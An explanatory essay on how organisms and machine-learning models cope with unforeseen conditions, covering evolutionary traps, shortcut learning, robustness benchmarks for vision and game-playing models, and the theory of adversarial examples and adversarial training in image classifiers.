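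### Many bets or one policy

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight separated risk, which people can express in probabilities, from uncertainty, which they can't. Knightian uncertainty, as the second kind is now called, concerns events that nobody foresaw. The invention of the wheel was uncertain in this sense, unlike a spin of roulette, because anyone able to describe the wheel well enough to give its invention a probability would already have invented it. The economist Milton Friedman rejected the distinction and thought economists could treat people as if they gave every conceivable event a probability. Lehman and colleagues reply that a cave dweller had no basis for estimating when someone would invent the graphics processor. Their argument doesn't really depend on who is right, because in practice developers leave many events out of training, even if an ideal reasoner could have given those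 events probabilities.

Their main biological example is the zebra mussel, which reached the Great Lakes from Europe in the late 1980s in ships' ballast tanks. Although its ancestors had never lived in the lakes, it spread rapidly, outcompeted native species and clogged water pipes. They contrast it with a hypothetical self-driving car trained only on American data and put on British roads with no further training. In early 2025 they thought the car was very unlikely to succeed, whereas American tourists manage the switch, if uncomfortably.

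Lehman and colleagues call evolution's strategy diversify-and-filter. Each genome amounts to a bet on how to survive, reproduction keeps supplying new bets, and time removes the losers. Most machine learning follows what they call anticipate-and-train. Developers collect the problems they can think of, train a single policy (a rule for choosing actions) until it handles them, and release it into a world that goes on changing. They give four conditions that together make evolved organisms robust to the unforeseen:

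1. Lineages have to persist, and the test has no time limit. A way of life can fail after a hundred million years.
2. Lineages keep diversifying, so many different bets are in play at once.
3. Each species is part of the surroundings of others, so a new adaptation in one creates a new situation for the rest.
4. Mutation can change almost anything about an organism, including how it learns and how its body develops.

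Some of the resulting adaptations are very simple. Toads try to eat small moving things and avoid large ones, and mice fear open spaces. Such crude rules can work against a predator that no toad or mouse has met before.

### The fixed environment in reinforcement learning

Lehman and colleagues direct most of their criticism at reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives rewards and adjusts its policy to collect more of them. In its standard form, training looks for the policy *π* that maximizes

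$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{e\sim P}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R_{t+1}\Big]$$

where *P* is the distribution that supplies the training environments *e*, *R* is the reward at each step, and *γ* is a discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. An environment outside *P* contributes nothing to *J*. Suppose two policies behave identically in every training environment, but on meeting something strange one stops and the other drives on. They get exactly the same score, so training has no reason to prefer the cautious one.

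To prepare a model for unfamiliar conditions, researchers often vary its training environments, for example by randomizing the lighting or the friction of the floor. Others train a model on a family of tasks so that it learns to adapt to a new one. Lehman and colleagues respond that both methods still assume new conditions will fall within a range someone has specified, and that training doesn't reward the model for coping with anything outside that range.

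They also don't expect generalization to solve this problem. A network that has learned which mushrooms are edible from the size and thickness of their caps will classify a new species as edible if its measurements fall among those of the edible ones. A sensible forager leaves an unknown mushroom alone, because a mistake could be fatal. Detecting that the mushroom is new would help, but the forager also needs to know how to respond.

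The discount factor also limits how far ahead rewards matter. With *γ* = 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 0.004% of an immediate one. For a robot that chooses ten actions a second, almost nothing more than two minutes ahead matters. Training is also usually split into separate episodes. A robot can then gain a little speed by wearing out its motors, because the damage never carries over into the next episode.

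The criticism of the formula seems right, but natural selection doesn't account for unseen conditions either. It doesn't favor a gene today for being able to save its carriers in a future drought, and it may remove the gene if it reduces fitness now. Evolution instead has a large and varied population, and the process continues after most of that population has failed. The argument therefore depends on how often these variants fail, and Lehman and colleagues offer only what they call "proof-by-example" on that question.

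The driving example is also dated. In 2025 the British company Wayve reported that its driving model, developed mainly in the UK, performed as well in the US after training on about 500 hours of American driving data. The model still doesn't meet the original challenge, because it needed further training, though not much. The tourists don't quite meet it either, since they know before they land that the traffic will be on the other side.

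### Invasive species and the failures nobody sees

Zebra mussels are famous because they succeeded, but judging how well animals do in new places requires counting the failures too. The best records come from deliberate releases. Matthew Cock and colleagues counted 6,158 introductions, up to 2010, of insects brought to a new country to control insect pests. About 33% led to a lasting population, and 10% controlled the pest satisfactorily. Specialists had chosen these insects for the job, so accidental arrivals probably do worse.

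Vertebrates do somewhat better. In 2005, Jonathan Jeschke and David Strayer reported that about half of the bird, mammal and freshwater fish species introduced between Europe and North America established themselves, and about half of those went on to spread. An older rule of thumb puts each step at 10%. The vertebrate figures count a species as established if any one of its introductions worked, so the success rate per attempt is lower. Accidental introductions that fail are also rarely recorded.

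The mussels' new home was also less foreign than its distance from their native range might suggest. They come from the region of the Black and Caspian Seas and had spread through Europe's canals and lakes for more than a century before they crossed the Atlantic, so they could already live in temperate fresh water and travel on boats. Individual mussels, however, hardly ever survive to breed, and a car that failed as often would not be considered robust. A female can release hundreds of thousands of eggs in a season, but in a population of steady size, only about two of her lifetime's eggs, on average, become breeding adults.

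Over longer periods, whole species fail. Palaeontologists commonly estimate that more than 99% of the species that ever lived are extinct. But this figure covers over three billion years and includes species that changed into others rather than dying out. Still, many species did die out when conditions changed quickly. Estimates for the worst mass extinction, about 252 million years ago, range from roughly 80% to 96% of marine species. That extinction also killed the last trilobites. Lehman and colleagues note that the trilobites' way of life had worked for over 200 million years before better-equipped predators, such as early jawed fish, drove them into decline.

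Lehman and colleagues can accept all this, since discarding failures is half of their theory. But their theory also requires the survivors to be better prepared for the next surprise, which is true only if new dangers resemble old ones. Suppose half of all lineages have a 10% chance of dying out in each period and the other half have a 50% chance. After five periods, 59% of the sturdier lineages remain and 3% of the others, so sturdier lineages make up 95% of the survivors. But if that sturdiness doesn't help against the next danger, the survivors are no better prepared for it than the lost lineages would have been.

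Fossil evidence is mixed on whether groups of organisms that have lasted longer are less likely to go extinct. Lehman and colleagues appeal to the Lindy effect, the idea that something adaptable that has already lasted a long time is likely to last longer than something untested. But in 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen reported that, for many groups, the chance of extinction hardly depended on how long they had existed. Some later studies of marine fossils found that younger groups died out more often. If filtering by survival does produce general robustness to surprises, the effect doesn't appear to be large.

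### An evolutionary trap, step by step

Animals sometimes fail in new conditions because they respond to cues that once led them to good choices but now lead them to bad ones. Biologists call this an evolutionary trap.

Mayflies spend most of their lives in water as larvae. The adults do not feed and live for a few hours or days, during which they must mate and lay their eggs in water. They find water by detecting the polarization of light reflected off its surface, which vibrates mostly horizontally when the surface is smooth. For most of the insects' history, hardly anything else on land reflected large amounts of such light, so a female that laid her eggs wherever she saw it nearly always laid them in water.

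Dry asphalt also reflects polarized light, because it is smooth and its dark surface sends back little other light to dilute the polarized part. In 1998 György Kriska, Gábor Horváth and Sándor Andrikovics described mayflies in Hungary swarming and mating above asphalt roads, then laying their eggs on them. To check that the mayflies were responding to polarization, they laid out test surfaces near the swarms. Shiny black plastic, which polarizes light strongly, attracted the insects, but shiny white plastic and aluminium foil did not. Eggs laid on the road dry out and die. A female may lay thousands of eggs in one batch, so a single mistake can kill all her offspring, and she doesn't live long enough to learn from it.

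The ability to learn may not help a mammal if its first mistake is fatal. In 1935 people brought cane toads to Australia to eat beetles in the sugar cane, and the highly poisonous toads spread across the north of the country. Lehman and colleagues say a sensible forager would not eat an unknown mushroom, but the northern quoll, a cat-sized marsupial, attacks the toads as it would a frog. Its numbers collapsed in many places as the toads arrived.

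A few quoll populations have survived alongside the toads, and their offspring tend to leave toads alone even if they have never met one. This is diversify-and-filter, and most of the quolls died in the process. Researchers have also fed captive quolls small pieces of toad meat laced with a drug that causes nausea. Many then avoided toads and survived longer in the wild. This is anticipate-and-train, because someone had to foresee that the quolls would encounter toads.

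### Shortcut learning

Trained networks make much the same kind of mistake. In shortcut learning, a model learns a rule that works on its training data and on test data from the same source, but the rule relies on features its developers did not intend. In a well-known example from 2018, Sara Beery and colleagues described image classifiers that recognized cows in pastures but often missed them on beaches.

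Suppose 95% of the training pictures of cows show grass and 95% of the other pictures don't. The rule "grass means cow" is then right 95% of the time. A rule based on the animal's shape might eventually reach 99%, but it is harder to learn and may do worse than the grass rule early in training. Each training step follows whatever lowers the error fastest, so the network comes to depend on grass, and the pictures that contradict the grass rule may be too few to correct this. The grass rule misses every cow on a beach. An ordinary test set wouldn't reveal the problem, because most of its cows also stand on grass.

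Medical data contain shortcuts that are harder for people to notice. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues studied networks that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays. A network could identify almost perfectly which hospital an image came from, and because pneumonia was much more common at some hospitals than at others, the hospital helped predict the diagnosis. In several comparisons the networks did worse on images from a hospital they had not trained on.

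The mayfly also relies on a shortcut, detecting polarized light rather than water, just as the classifier detects grass rather than cows. But the network's developers often had a few counterexamples, such as pictures of cows on beaches, and could have collected more, whereas mayflies could not have encountered roads before people built them.

### Altered and unusual pictures

In experiments that showed people and networks the same distorted pictures, people used to do clearly better. In 2018 Robert Geirhos and colleagues found that standard classifiers fell behind people as noise or blur increased. A network trained on one type of distortion could beat people on that type but still fail on another that looked similar. In 2021 Geirhos and colleagues compared 52 models with 90 people on 17 sets of altered images, and the best models matched or exceeded human accuracy on most sets. Those models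 had generally been trained on far more pictures than standard classifiers, but they still tended to make mistakes on different pictures than people did.

Since then researchers have moved from classifiers to vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and reply in words. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters on pictures altered in 133 ways. The main results cover nine of the models on two sets of multiple-choice questions: MMBench, where the picture matters a great deal, and the harder MMMU-Pro.

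How bad a picture looked was a poor predictor of how much the models' scores fell. On MMBench, severely darkening pictures lowered scores by 1.6 percentage points on average, while the mildest glass blur, which resembles a view through textured glass, lowered them by 8.1. The largest drops, up to 34 points, came from resampling a picture at a different resolution and from warping it. Turning pictures upside down lowered scores more than 39 of the 42 strongest graded alterations did. This result is partly unfair to the models, because turning a picture upside down also inverts any writing and can change the right answer to a question about what is above what.

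Saxena and colleagues also asked the questions without any pictures, to see how well the models could guess. Molmo2-8B scored 88.4% with intact pictures and about 40% without any, a difference of 48.4 points. The most damaging alteration lowered its score by 33.9 points, or 70% of that difference. Size gave little protection, as the worst loss was 26 points for the smallest Qwen3-VL model and 29 for the largest. Here too, average losses were much smaller than the worst ones. Over all 133 alterations, the largest Qwen3-VL model lost only about 1.7 points on average, and most mild alterations lowered most models' scores by a point or less.

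Irrelevant details can also mislead a model even when the picture is clear. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, added something true but irrelevant to each of 506 pictures, such as an extra label, without changing the right answer. The accuracy of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, fell from 76.7% to 69.2%. The newer GPT-5 fell from 81.6% to 78.1%, a net loss of about 18 questions. Training models to reason at length before answering did not protect them. Five reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-VL lost between 8.1 and 12.8 points, compared with 6.3 for the original, and their reasoning often included the added detail as if it were evidence. By contrast, Sun and colleagues found that ordinary blur and noise affected the reasoning models in much the same way as the models they came from.

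The lowest scores come from pictures that researchers selected because models fail on them. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 22 models, including several versions of CLIP, an older system that matches pictures with text. One test, ImageNet-A, has 7,500 unaltered photographs that people label correctly about 90% of the time. Versions of CLIP trained to resist tiny changes meant to fool them scored 34% on it. Ordinary CLIP scored 38% on computer-generated pictures of animals in odd scenes, made from prompts like "two green dogs wearing clothes stretching on a foggy day". Jia and colleagues trace some of the errors to shortcuts, such as relying on written words in the picture rather than the object itself.

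These scores are closer to a worst case than to everyday performance. A photograph entered ImageNet-A only if an earlier type of network had misclassified it, and a search program refined the animal prompts until a classifier misclassified more than 84% of the resulting pictures. No one chose photographs because people mislabel them. SigLIP2, a newer model than CLIP, did better in nearly every test. The old gap in average accuracy on distorted pictures has largely closed for the best models, but a few ordinary changes can still cause large drops in accuracy.

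### Unfamiliar games

Coping with a new place takes more steps than labelling an odd picture, because it requires finding out what is there, what matters and what to do about it. The best-known test of this for AI is ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. It has 135 small turn-based games with no instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. A score of 100% means, roughly, completing every level in no more actions than the median person who completed it.

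Models improved on it very quickly. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) gives the scores of two earlier models and of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* analysed in September. The last three rows are from the results that ARC Prize released on December 4, as Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026*. A dash marks a missing score.

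| Model | Standard harness | Provider's own settings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

A harness is the software that shows the model each state of the game and carries out its moves. In the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. With the provider's settings, it also keeps its earlier reasoning from move to move, and the software condenses the history when it grows too long. These settings contain no knowledge of the games. Every human player could also remember their earlier thinking, so the right-hand column is arguably the closer match to the human test, although Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the harness for the near-perfect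 result because of the gap between the columns. The same kind of memory also helped GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which it solved all six levels, while no leading model had got past the first level in the standard harness.

With its reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people even when they won. The model wrote compact notes on each game's objects and rules and used them to plan.

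The foundation's claim that people can solve 100% of the games means only that at least two participants finished each one. In ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, 458 members of the public each saw a game once, and 145 of the 342 attempts listed for the 25 public games (42%) succeeded. All ten players finished the easiest game, but only two of fourteen finished one of the hardest. People had about ten minutes per game, and some may have given up for lack of interest, so these results don't show the limit of what they could do. But the foundation also revised or dropped games that were too hard for people, which gives people an advantage on the test.

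These results make part of Lehman and colleagues' January 2025 argument out of date. They cited earlier ARC puzzles as a sign that models struggle with tasks that have few similar examples in their training data, and models now learn new games more efficiently than most people. However, the games don't test Knightian uncertainty. Each game is new, but developers knew the format and could prepare for it, and ARC Prize itself points out that the rules are deterministic and the goals closed-ended. A player also loses only some actions by doing something foolish, while a quoll can die. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, called Astra impressive but said the key question was how robust its ability to model new worlds is, which three months of further scores on the same games cannot settle.

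### An individual, a species or the whole of life

The human results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much depends on whom one counts. A typical attempt fails, yet every game is solvable, because a panel of about ten people will usually include someone who manages it. If each member of a group succeeds with probability *q*, independently of the others, then

$$P(\text{at least one of } n \text{ succeeds}) = 1-(1-q)^n$$

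With *q* = 0.42 and ten people, this is 99.6%. At the 33% success rate of insects released for pest control, ten independent introductions would have a 98% chance of producing at least one lasting population. A species can therefore look extremely robust even when most of its members or introductions fail.

The fair comparison for a single trained model with fixed parameters is a single animal, and by that comparison organisms have no general advantage in unfamiliar conditions. Mayflies that lay their eggs on asphalt and quolls that eat poisonous toads do as badly as image classifiers that fail to recognize a cow on a beach. People are much better than older models at recognizing unusual photographs, and probably still more reliable than current ones under some kinds of distortion, but the best models now beat the typical person at learning unfamiliar games. There is little direct evidence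 about whether organisms or models would do better when a single mistake is fatal and neither has been prepared for the situation.

A species is fairly compared to a varied collection of models that developers keep retraining, not to a single model. The contrast that Lehman and colleagues draw holds up best here, because the formula assumes independent failures. Quolls differ from one another, and a few happened to dislike toads. Copies of a model have identical parameters, so a situation that causes one to fail will tend to cause them all to fail, and a thousand copies may be hardly safer than one. Lehman and colleagues give the example of hundreds of self-driving cars that meet the same rare weather on the same day and all fail.

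Lehman and colleagues think life as a whole would survive even a full-scale nuclear war, which seems likely given how many microbes live deep underground. The counterpart to life as a whole would be the entire field of machine learning, including the people who build new models and abandon old ones. Lehman and colleagues count science and market competition as diversify-and-filter processes, and AI development involves both. But it has been running for only a few decades, and many current models are variations on the transformer, trained on much of the same text.

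## Why small targeted changes to an input fool trained networks

An attacker who knows a network's parameters can design changes to target it. These can do much more damage than the untargeted blur, darkening and warping in those picture tests, even though they are much smaller, often too small for a person to notice. A standard image classifier that labels about 95% of pictures correctly can mislabel all of them after such changes.

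### Computing an adversarial example

Training uses the gradient of the loss to adjust a network's parameters. An attacker can instead keep the parameters fixed, calculate the gradient with respect to the input, and shift the pixels in a direction that raises the loss. This is a white-box attack, because it uses full knowledge of the parameters.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues write the attacker's problem in a general form. For a classifier *f* and an input *x*, find the change *r* that solves

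$$\min_{r}\ Q(r)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+r)\neq f(x),\ \ r\in C$$

where *Q* is the quantity to minimize and *C* is the set of changes the attacker may make. If *Q* is a norm, the solution is the smallest change that flips the label. More often, the attacker fixes a size *ε* and looks for the change within it that raises the loss most.

The simplest method takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, which moves every input value by exactly *ε*, up or down, whichever raises the loss:

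$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(f(x),y)\big)$$

In the best-known example from "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples", changing each pixel by at most *ε* = 0.007 made a network label a panda as a gibbon. That is roughly the smallest step in brightness that an ordinary image file can record. A stronger attack, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps, recalculates the gradient after each one, and pulls back any pixel that has moved further than *ε* from its original value.

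### Many small changes add up

A short calculation shows why targeted changes do so much more than random ones. Suppose a classifier computes a score by multiplying each of *d* input values by a weight and adding up the results, and that every weight is either +*m* or −*m*. An attacker who wants to lower the score reduces every value with a positive weight by *ε* and raises every value with a negative weight by *ε*. All *d* effects point the same way, so

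$$|\Delta_{\text{targeted}}|=\varepsilon m d$$

If a coin flip decides the direction for each value instead, most of the effects cancel. Their variances add up to *dε*²*m*², so the typical size of the total (its standard deviation) is

$$|\Delta_{\text{random}}|\approx\varepsilon m\sqrt{d}$$

The targeted change therefore moves the score √*d* times as far. A colour picture of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so the ratio is about 55. For a picture of 224 × 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, it is about 388.

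Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave in a largely linear way, since developers choose nearly linear components that are easy to train. If that is right, one step along the gradient should be enough to fool them, and training on random noise should hardly help, because noise rarely points in a harmful direction. On handwritten digits, a single step with *ε* = 0.25 made one network misclassify 89.4% of the test set, with an average confidence of 97.6%. After training with two kinds of noise of the same size, the network still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of the attacked images.

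But the calculation compares an attack with noise, not with the difference between a cat and a dog. If cats and dogs differed by 0.1 in every input value, in the directions that matter to the score, their scores would also move apart in proportion to *d*. A change of 0.03 per value could then never move a cat's score to a dog's. Thomas Tanay and Lewis Griffin raised a similar objection in 2016, arguing that the decision boundary is tilted so that it passes close to real pictures in directions in which those pictures hardly vary. Many small steps also fool networks much more reliably than one large step, which wouldn't happen if the networks were linear. Linearity explains why attacks change the score more than noise does, but not why networks rely on differences small enough for an attack to reverse.

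### Useful but fragile patterns

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that those small differences are real information about the label. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

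$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,]\ge\rho>0$$

It is robustly useful if some correlation remains after an attacker has made the most harmful allowed change to each input:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

A useful feature that fails this second test is non-robust. Suppose each of the 3,072 values in a small picture averages 0.01 above a baseline in cat pictures and 0.01 below it in other pictures, with independent random variation of 0.3. A guess based on one value is right about 51% of the time, while a guess based on the sum of all the values is right about 97% of the time. Random changes of 0.03 per value barely affect this accuracy. A targeted change that moves each value 0.03 toward the wrong answer outweighs the 0.01 signal and lowers accuracy to almost zero.

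Ordinary training leads a network to use this sum because doing so lowers the average loss. The sum is a shortcut, like recognizing cows in pictures by the grass, but unlike the grass, it isn't visible to people.

Ilyas and colleagues tested their explanation by building new training sets from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 × 32 colour pictures in ten classes. For one set, they chose a random target class for each picture, changed the picture very slightly so that an ordinary network put it in that class, and relabelled it to match. To a person, almost all of these pictures look mislabelled, such as a dog labelled as a ship. Yet a new network trained only on this set labelled 63% of the normal test pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The tiny changes must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in unaltered pictures of the target classes.

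For another set, they started from a network that already resisted attacks. They rebuilt each picture so that only the features this network used were still related to the label. Ordinary training on the rebuilt pictures produced a fairly robust network. When they repeated the procedure starting from a non-robust network, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness.

If this explanation is right, an attack on one network should often fool another, because both have learned similar patterns from similar data. Attacks do often transfer this way. But some adversarial examples don't seem to involve useful patterns. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some, and a new network trained on them could not learn to classify normal pictures. Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples may have other causes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls examples of this type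 "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots specific to one set of weights.

The boundary between robust and fragile features may also be less clear than the experiments suggest. According to *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), many fragile features respond to small fragments of patterns that people also use, and the fragments look meaningless only in isolation. If so, a network can't easily discard the fragile features without losing something useful.

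### How much of the input space each class fills

Other explanations attribute adversarial examples to high dimensionality. Around 2018, several groups of theorists showed that, under certain assumptions about the data, if a classifier makes some mistakes in a high-dimensional space, nearly every input must be close to one it misclassifies. This would make adversarial examples unavoidable for any system, however it was trained. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) instead blame the high dimensionality of the region of input space that a network assigns to each class, which training can change.

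They call this region the class's perceptual manifold. For class *c* and pictures with *D* values between 0 and 1, it contains every input that the network puts in the class with more than 90% confidence:

$$\text{PM}_c=\{x\in[0,1]^D : p(c\mid x)>0.9\}$$

To sample it, they started from pictures of random noise and followed the gradient until the network's confidence in the class passed 90%. They then measured how many directions the samples spread out in, using the participation ratio

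$$d_{\text{PR}}=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

where *λ<sub>j</sub>* is the variance of the samples along the *j*th principal direction. If the samples vary equally in *k* directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is *k*.

For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the ratio was about 3,060 of a possible 3,072. For real pictures of the same class it was about 10, and a second method of estimating dimension gave about 20. Volume grows exponentially with dimension. Doubling a region's width in every direction multiplies its volume by about 1,000 in ten dimensions, and by a number with more than 900 digits in 3,060 dimensions. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that the network confidently accepts exponentially many pictures that no person would. Most of their samples look like noise. CLIP gave similar results, even for a meaningless string of letters.

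If a region fills nearly all of the space, every picture should be close to it. To make this precise, they model the region as a *d*-dimensional ellipsoid with a random centre and derive the expected squared distance to it from a random point:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{distance}^2\big]\approx\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\Big\{0,\ \sqrt{\tfrac{d}{6}}-R_{\text{eff}}\Big\}^2$$

The 6 appears because the squared difference between two independent random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 1/6. The ellipsoid has no width in *D* − *d* directions, so each of these adds 1/6 on average to the squared distance between the point and the ellipsoid. In the other *d* directions combined, the point is about √(*d*/6) from the ellipsoid's centre, and the ellipsoid covers *R*<sub>eff</sub> of that distance, where *R*<sub>eff</sub> is the root mean square of its radii.

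For *D* = 3,072, two random points have an expected squared distance of 512. Salvatore and colleagues' simulations, with radii between 6 and 30, gave about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids and about 50 for full-dimensional ones. The formula gives about 11 for the full-dimensional case because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere. Even 50 is far more than the usual attack on CIFAR-10 allows. That attack may change each value by up to 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range, so its squared length is at most about 3. The model therefore shows why more dimensions bring the region closer, but it doesn't show that an attack can reach it.

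The main test used 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0% to over 70%. As predicted, the more robust networks had lower-dimensional regions that lay further from random noise, with the average squared distance rising from near zero to about 600. A few classes in the most robust networks had participation ratios of only 80 to 140, and the samples for these classes were recognizable as deer, dogs and horses. On average, though, even the most robust networks had a ratio of about 250, far above that of real pictures. A smaller set of ImageNet networks, which classify larger photographs, showed the same trends.

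This evidence is weaker than it looks because the two measurements overlap. Random noise has a participation ratio of almost 3,072, so if a network accepts noise after a tiny change, the samples remain close to noise and the ratio must be high. If the samples need larger changes, the ratio must fall. Strictly speaking, every such region has all 3,072 dimensions, since a picture well inside it can move a little in any direction without leaving. The figure of 10 to 20 also describes only a collection of photographs, and leaves out other images that a person would confidently call a dog, such as drawings and grainy photographs.

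The correlation also doesn't show whether low-dimensional regions cause robustness or result from it. None of the 18 networks had been trained specifically to have low-dimensional regions, so training against attacks may produce both the robustness and the low-dimensional regions. A better test would be to reduce the regions' dimension directly and see whether robustness increases.

The three explanations are largely compatible. A network could learn thousands of faint but useful patterns, combine them almost linearly, and so have regions that pass close to every picture. The first two explanations best explain why attacks transfer and why noise is harmless, while the geometric account also draws attention to the nonsense pictures that networks classify with high confidence.

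### Training on attacks

The most successful defence so far is adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples made against itself. It replaces the usual average loss with the worst-case loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

The developer chooses the parameters *θ* to minimize the maximum loss an attacker can cause by choosing *δ*. At each step, the training program attacks the current network to find a harmful *δ* for each picture, then adjusts *θ* to lower the loss on the altered pictures. In the cat example above, the network would learn to ignore differences of 0.01, since the attack always reverses them, and to rely on differences larger than 0.03.

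Goodfellow and colleagues trained their network on inputs altered by a single-step attack, which cut its error under the same attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. In 2017 Aleksander Madry and colleagues introduced the many-step version that most later work builds on. According to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), a typical ten-step attack makes each round of training take about nine times as much computation.

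Adversarial training also needs far more data than ordinary training. Partway through, robustness on new pictures often starts to fall even though the training loss is still improving. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) describes extra training pictures made by diffusion models, a type of image generator, as probably the best remedy to date. Recent robust networks have added tens or hundreds of millions of generated pictures to CIFAR-10's 50,000 real training pictures.

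Robust networks are also less accurate on unaltered pictures, as one would expect if they have to give up useful but fragile features. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 184 robust networks with ordinary ones that had the same or a similar architecture. Under the usual CIFAR-10 attack size, the robust networks were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate. The loss was 8.5 points on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. About half of the comparisons used a related architecture because no figure existed for the exact one. When only exact matches were counted, the CIFAR-100 loss was 14 points and the other two hardly changed.

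The protection is also partly specific to the kind of attack used in training. One of Huang and colleagues' networks, trained against ℓ∞ changes, classified 73.7% of pictures correctly under ℓ2 changes of length 0.5, compared with about 86% for the best networks trained against ℓ2 changes. This is roughly what one would expect from highly optimized tolerance, because training optimizes the network against the disturbance that the developers chose.

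### The best robust accuracy so far

Researchers usually measure progress on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks that may change each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its range (an ℓ∞ limit). The public leaderboard RobustBench tracks the results. Sven Gowal and colleagues made a large advance in 2020 with bigger networks and more data, and Zekai Wang and colleagues made another in 2023 with better generated images. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports what appears to be the highest accuracy under these attacks so far, 74.97%, for a vision transformer.

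| Network | Year | Accuracy, unaltered pictures | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard training | – | 94.8% | 0% |
| Madry and colleagues | 2017 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| Gowal and colleagues | 2020 | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| Wang and colleagues | 2023 | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| Wu and colleagues | 2025 | 95.8% | 75.0% |
| Huang and colleagues | 2026 | 95.1% | 72.0% |

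Wu and colleagues' network is not on the leaderboard. Bartoldson and colleagues' network still ranked first in a copy from April 2026. The transformer is also slightly more accurate on unaltered pictures than the leaderboard's standard network, so more data and a larger model can make up for the usual loss of accuracy. However, the same resources would probably help an ordinary network too.

Better attacks have already lowered some scores. The MeanSparse method seemed to reach 75.28%, but a stronger attack brought it down to 73.10%. Four networks published as defences score below 2% on the leaderboard. RobustBench also excludes defences that use randomness when classifying, because attacks designed for them often succeed, as Huang and colleagues explain.

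Robust accuracy is much lower on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, Wu and colleagues reached 44.1%, compared with 42.7% for the best network on the RobustBench list. On ImageNet, Huang and colleagues' best result was 56.4%, against changes half as large as those used on CIFAR-10.

### A predicted ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether larger networks and more data would eventually close the gap. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million generated pictures of varying quality, and fitted a formula for the loss:

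$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

*N* is the number of parameters, *D* is now the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants. The constants *B* and *E* depend on the quality of the pictures. As *N* and *D* grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but *E* remains.

The formula suggested that the previous record-holding network was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. A network less than a third of its size, trained on more pictures with the same amount of computation, scored 71.6%, compared with the larger network's 70.7%. Training with more computation then produced the 73.7% record.

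The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90% even with unlimited pictures of perfect quality. Getting close to that would take about 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations, hundreds of millions of times as many as the record network needed. The prediction is a long extrapolation from networks that scored below 75%, all with one type of architecture. A different architecture or training method might have a different ceiling.

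To find out where the last 10% might come from, three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the altered test pictures that had fooled the team's best network, 2,629 out of 10,000. The team counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures were invalid, because the attack had changed what they showed or, in some cases, made it unclear. For 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network.

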